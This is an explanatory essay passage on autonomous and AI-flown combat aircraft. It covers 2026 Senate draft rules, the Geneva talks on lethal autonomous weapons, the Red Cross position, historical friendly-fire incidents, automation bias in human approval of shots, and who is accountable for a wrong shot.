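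In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill with more specific requirements. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) lists human supervision, a way to intervene or stop the system, and fail-safe mechanisms for manual control. Manual control could be difficult to provide on the YFQ-44A, which wasn't designed for remote piloting. The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The requirements listed in the article don't include human approval of each shot.

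According to Just Security, there were no reports by July 2026 that the United States had deployed a fully autonomous offensive weapon, although the Pentagon hadn't directly confirmed that it hadn't. An officer mentioned a "target" button for the first CCAs, which suggests that a person will select these jets' targets at first.

### The Red Cross and the Geneva talks

The International Committee of the Red Cross has expressed "serious concerns about ceding life-and-death decisions to sensors and software". In October 2023, its president and the UN Secretary-General jointly called for international rules and said that "human control must be retained in life and death decisions", Task & Purpose reported.

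The full Red Cross position is less absolute than that sentence. Since 2021 it has recommended a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects people can't adequately predict, and on those that target people. For other autonomous weapons, it wants limits on the targets, area and duration of an attack, along with effective human supervision. It would therefore allow some weapons that fire without a person approving each shot. Air combat is a hard case for this approach because a fighter is a military object but usually has a person in it.

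On 21 November 2026, countries meeting in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules, with a deadline in 2028. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that they agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord but didn't commit to making it binding. About 100 countries had wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026).

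The talks take place under a convention that decides by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement. The negotiators also have to settle what they are regulating, because there is no agreed international definition of a lethal autonomous weapon (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement" but accepted that people could see the glass as half empty. The half-empty view seems more accurate, since the UN Secretary-General had wanted a binding deal in 2026 and got two more years of talks.

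### The case for letting software fire

Kendall's main argument is about speed. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, he told a conference after his flight that threats were becoming too fast and complex for people to process. His argument is convincing for a missile that will hit in five seconds, but weaker for long-range combat, where a pilot may have a minute or more to decide.

Separating the three decisions also removes some of the time pressure. A pilot can select the target at 30 miles and authorise an attack, and the software can then wait for the best moment to fire. This keeps the software's advantage in timing while leaving the choice of target to a person. The risk is that something changes after the approval. An airliner might cross behind the target, or the software might lose track of the enemy and start tracking a friendly jet.

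The other main argument concerns lost communications. CSIS says an enemy can cut an uncrewed vehicle off from its operator by jamming, and that distance or terrain can do the same. An enemy could use jamming to disarm a jet that needs a link to fire, but if the jet may fire without one, nobody can call off a mistaken attack. The directive only partly addresses this problem. A weapon that can't finish an attack within the time and area its operator intended must stop or get more input, but it may be able to continue alone within those limits.

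A pilot aboard can approve a shot without a radio, so the risk of losing communications is a reason either to put a person in the cockpit or to let software fire without human approval.

CSIS also reports that after the United States lost an F-15E over Iran in April 2026, the rescue of its two crew members involved 155 aircraft and hundreds of personnel. That is a strong argument for flying the jet without a crew, but it doesn't show that software should decide when the jet fires, because a pilot in another aircraft could still make that decision.

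Kendall added that a rival might "turn the dial" and make its software less cautious about what it attacks. The rival's jets would then fire sooner, which could give them an advantage in some fights. But they would also shoot down more of their own side's aircraft, so less caution wouldn't necessarily make them more effective.

### People shoot at the wrong targets too

One argument for human approval is that a person might notice if software misidentifies a target. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes commanding a US Army Ranger platoon in a 2009 firefight in Afghanistan. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all indicated that an enemy was approaching. He authorised them to fire, and they wounded two Rangers.

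Ramos thinks AI might have helped him by flagging contradictions in what he was hearing, but he opposes letting it make the decision to fire in close ground combat. He argues that it can match patterns but can't judge what a person in a window intends. His own story is an awkward example because a human made the mistake. He also accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, where conditions are much less confusing.

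A person in the cockpit can control the decision to fire and still get it wrong. In 1994, two American F-15 pilots flew past two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, mistook them for Iraqi helicopters and shot them down, killing all 26 people aboard. Both pilots had looked at their targets and controlled their own weapons. No public test of an AI-flown fighter has measured whether a person and software together make fewer errors than either would alone, which is what matters for safety.

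Some people would object to software deciding to fire even if it made fewer errors than a person. They believe a person should consider whether to kill another person and be answerable for it. Having a pilot in the cockpit doesn't meet this objection if the pilot approves every request without looking.

### Deciding or just approving

*AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses told Congress in September that human approval might not ensure control, because AI leaves people less time to intervene. This was testimony rather than an experiment, but simple arithmetic supports the concern. Suppose a pilot commands four drones, each drone requests permission to fire within the same 30 seconds, and checking a target properly takes 15 seconds. The pilot can check only two targets, and must either approve the other two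 without checking them or miss the shots.

Operators can accept a mistake by their software even when there is only one target. In March 2003, during the Iraq War, an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The battery's software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radar missile. The operators had about a minute to decide, which is fairly long for air combat, and could have held their fire, but they accepted the classification.

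But people don't always approve software's recommendations automatically. In the tornado experiment by Hartzler and colleagues, participants checked most recommendations and rejected most of the poor ones they checked, though they were not under fire.

Their results also show that human approval could block many good shots. Suppose software proposes 1,000 shots, 20 of them at the wrong target, and pilots check them all. If the pilots, like the participants, accept 71% of the good ones and 26% of the poor ones, they would let through about 5 of the wrong shots but also block about 284 of the 980 good ones. Trained pilots might do much better, but poor recommendations were common in the experiment, so people had a reason to stay alert. A pilot whose software had been right 200 times in a row might start to overtrust it and stop checking.

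A better experiment would put fighter pilots in a simulator, have the software occasionally mark a friendly jet as hostile, and vary how long the pilots had to respond. If they caught most of the errors with 30 seconds but almost none with three, an air force would know roughly how much time pilots need for their approval to be a real decision.

### Who is responsible for a wrong shot?

Kendall responded to concerns about accountability by saying that humans still create, test, field and use these machines. The laws of armed conflict already apply, he said, and "we have to figure out how to hold those people accountable". The principle is reasonable, but his wording implies that nobody has fully worked out how to apply it.

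One objection is that so many people share the responsibility that none of them has enough of it to be blamed. Suppose a CCA shoots down an airliner. One company wrote the agent and another built the jet. Senior officials approved the weapon, a commander chose the area, and a pilot in an F-35 ordered the attack. The engineers couldn't have foreseen the attack on that airliner, and the pilot couldn't inspect the neural network. We normally blame people for a death when they could have foreseen and prevented it, and each of these people might truthfully say they couldn't have.

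Just Security gives a similar example in which a commander sends drones to attack a particular formation of enemy tanks. By the time the drones arrive 20 minutes later, the tanks have scattered, and the drones start searching for them one by one. If the drones then attack something unlawfully, it is unclear whether the commander who approved the attack on the original formation is responsible. The problem could be worse in the air, because fighters flying at 500 miles an hour could be more than 160 miles away after 20 minutes.

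Kendall could answer that shared responsibility is nothing new. After an airliner crash, investigators can fault the manufacturer, the airline and the regulator. A military could also decide beforehand that one named commander will answer for whatever a jet attacks, which would give that commander a strong reason to refuse software they didn't trust. But it would be unfair to punish a commander for a fault that no commander could have found, and a military might find it convenient to do so.

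Human approval makes responsibility clearer, at least when the person has time to think. Ramos told his commander immediately that the decision to fire had been his, and nobody had to reconstruct who had made it. A pilot with two seconds to approve a shot would be just as easy to identify but would deserve much less blame.

The Senate committee's draft would help investigators by requiring systems to record the data and logic behind each choice of target. It would also set up a central collection of reports on failures and near misses. For a trained agent, such records could show what data it received and what it did, but they might not show why it mistook an airliner for a bomber. Without knowing that, investigators would find it hard to say whether the engineers should have caught the fault.
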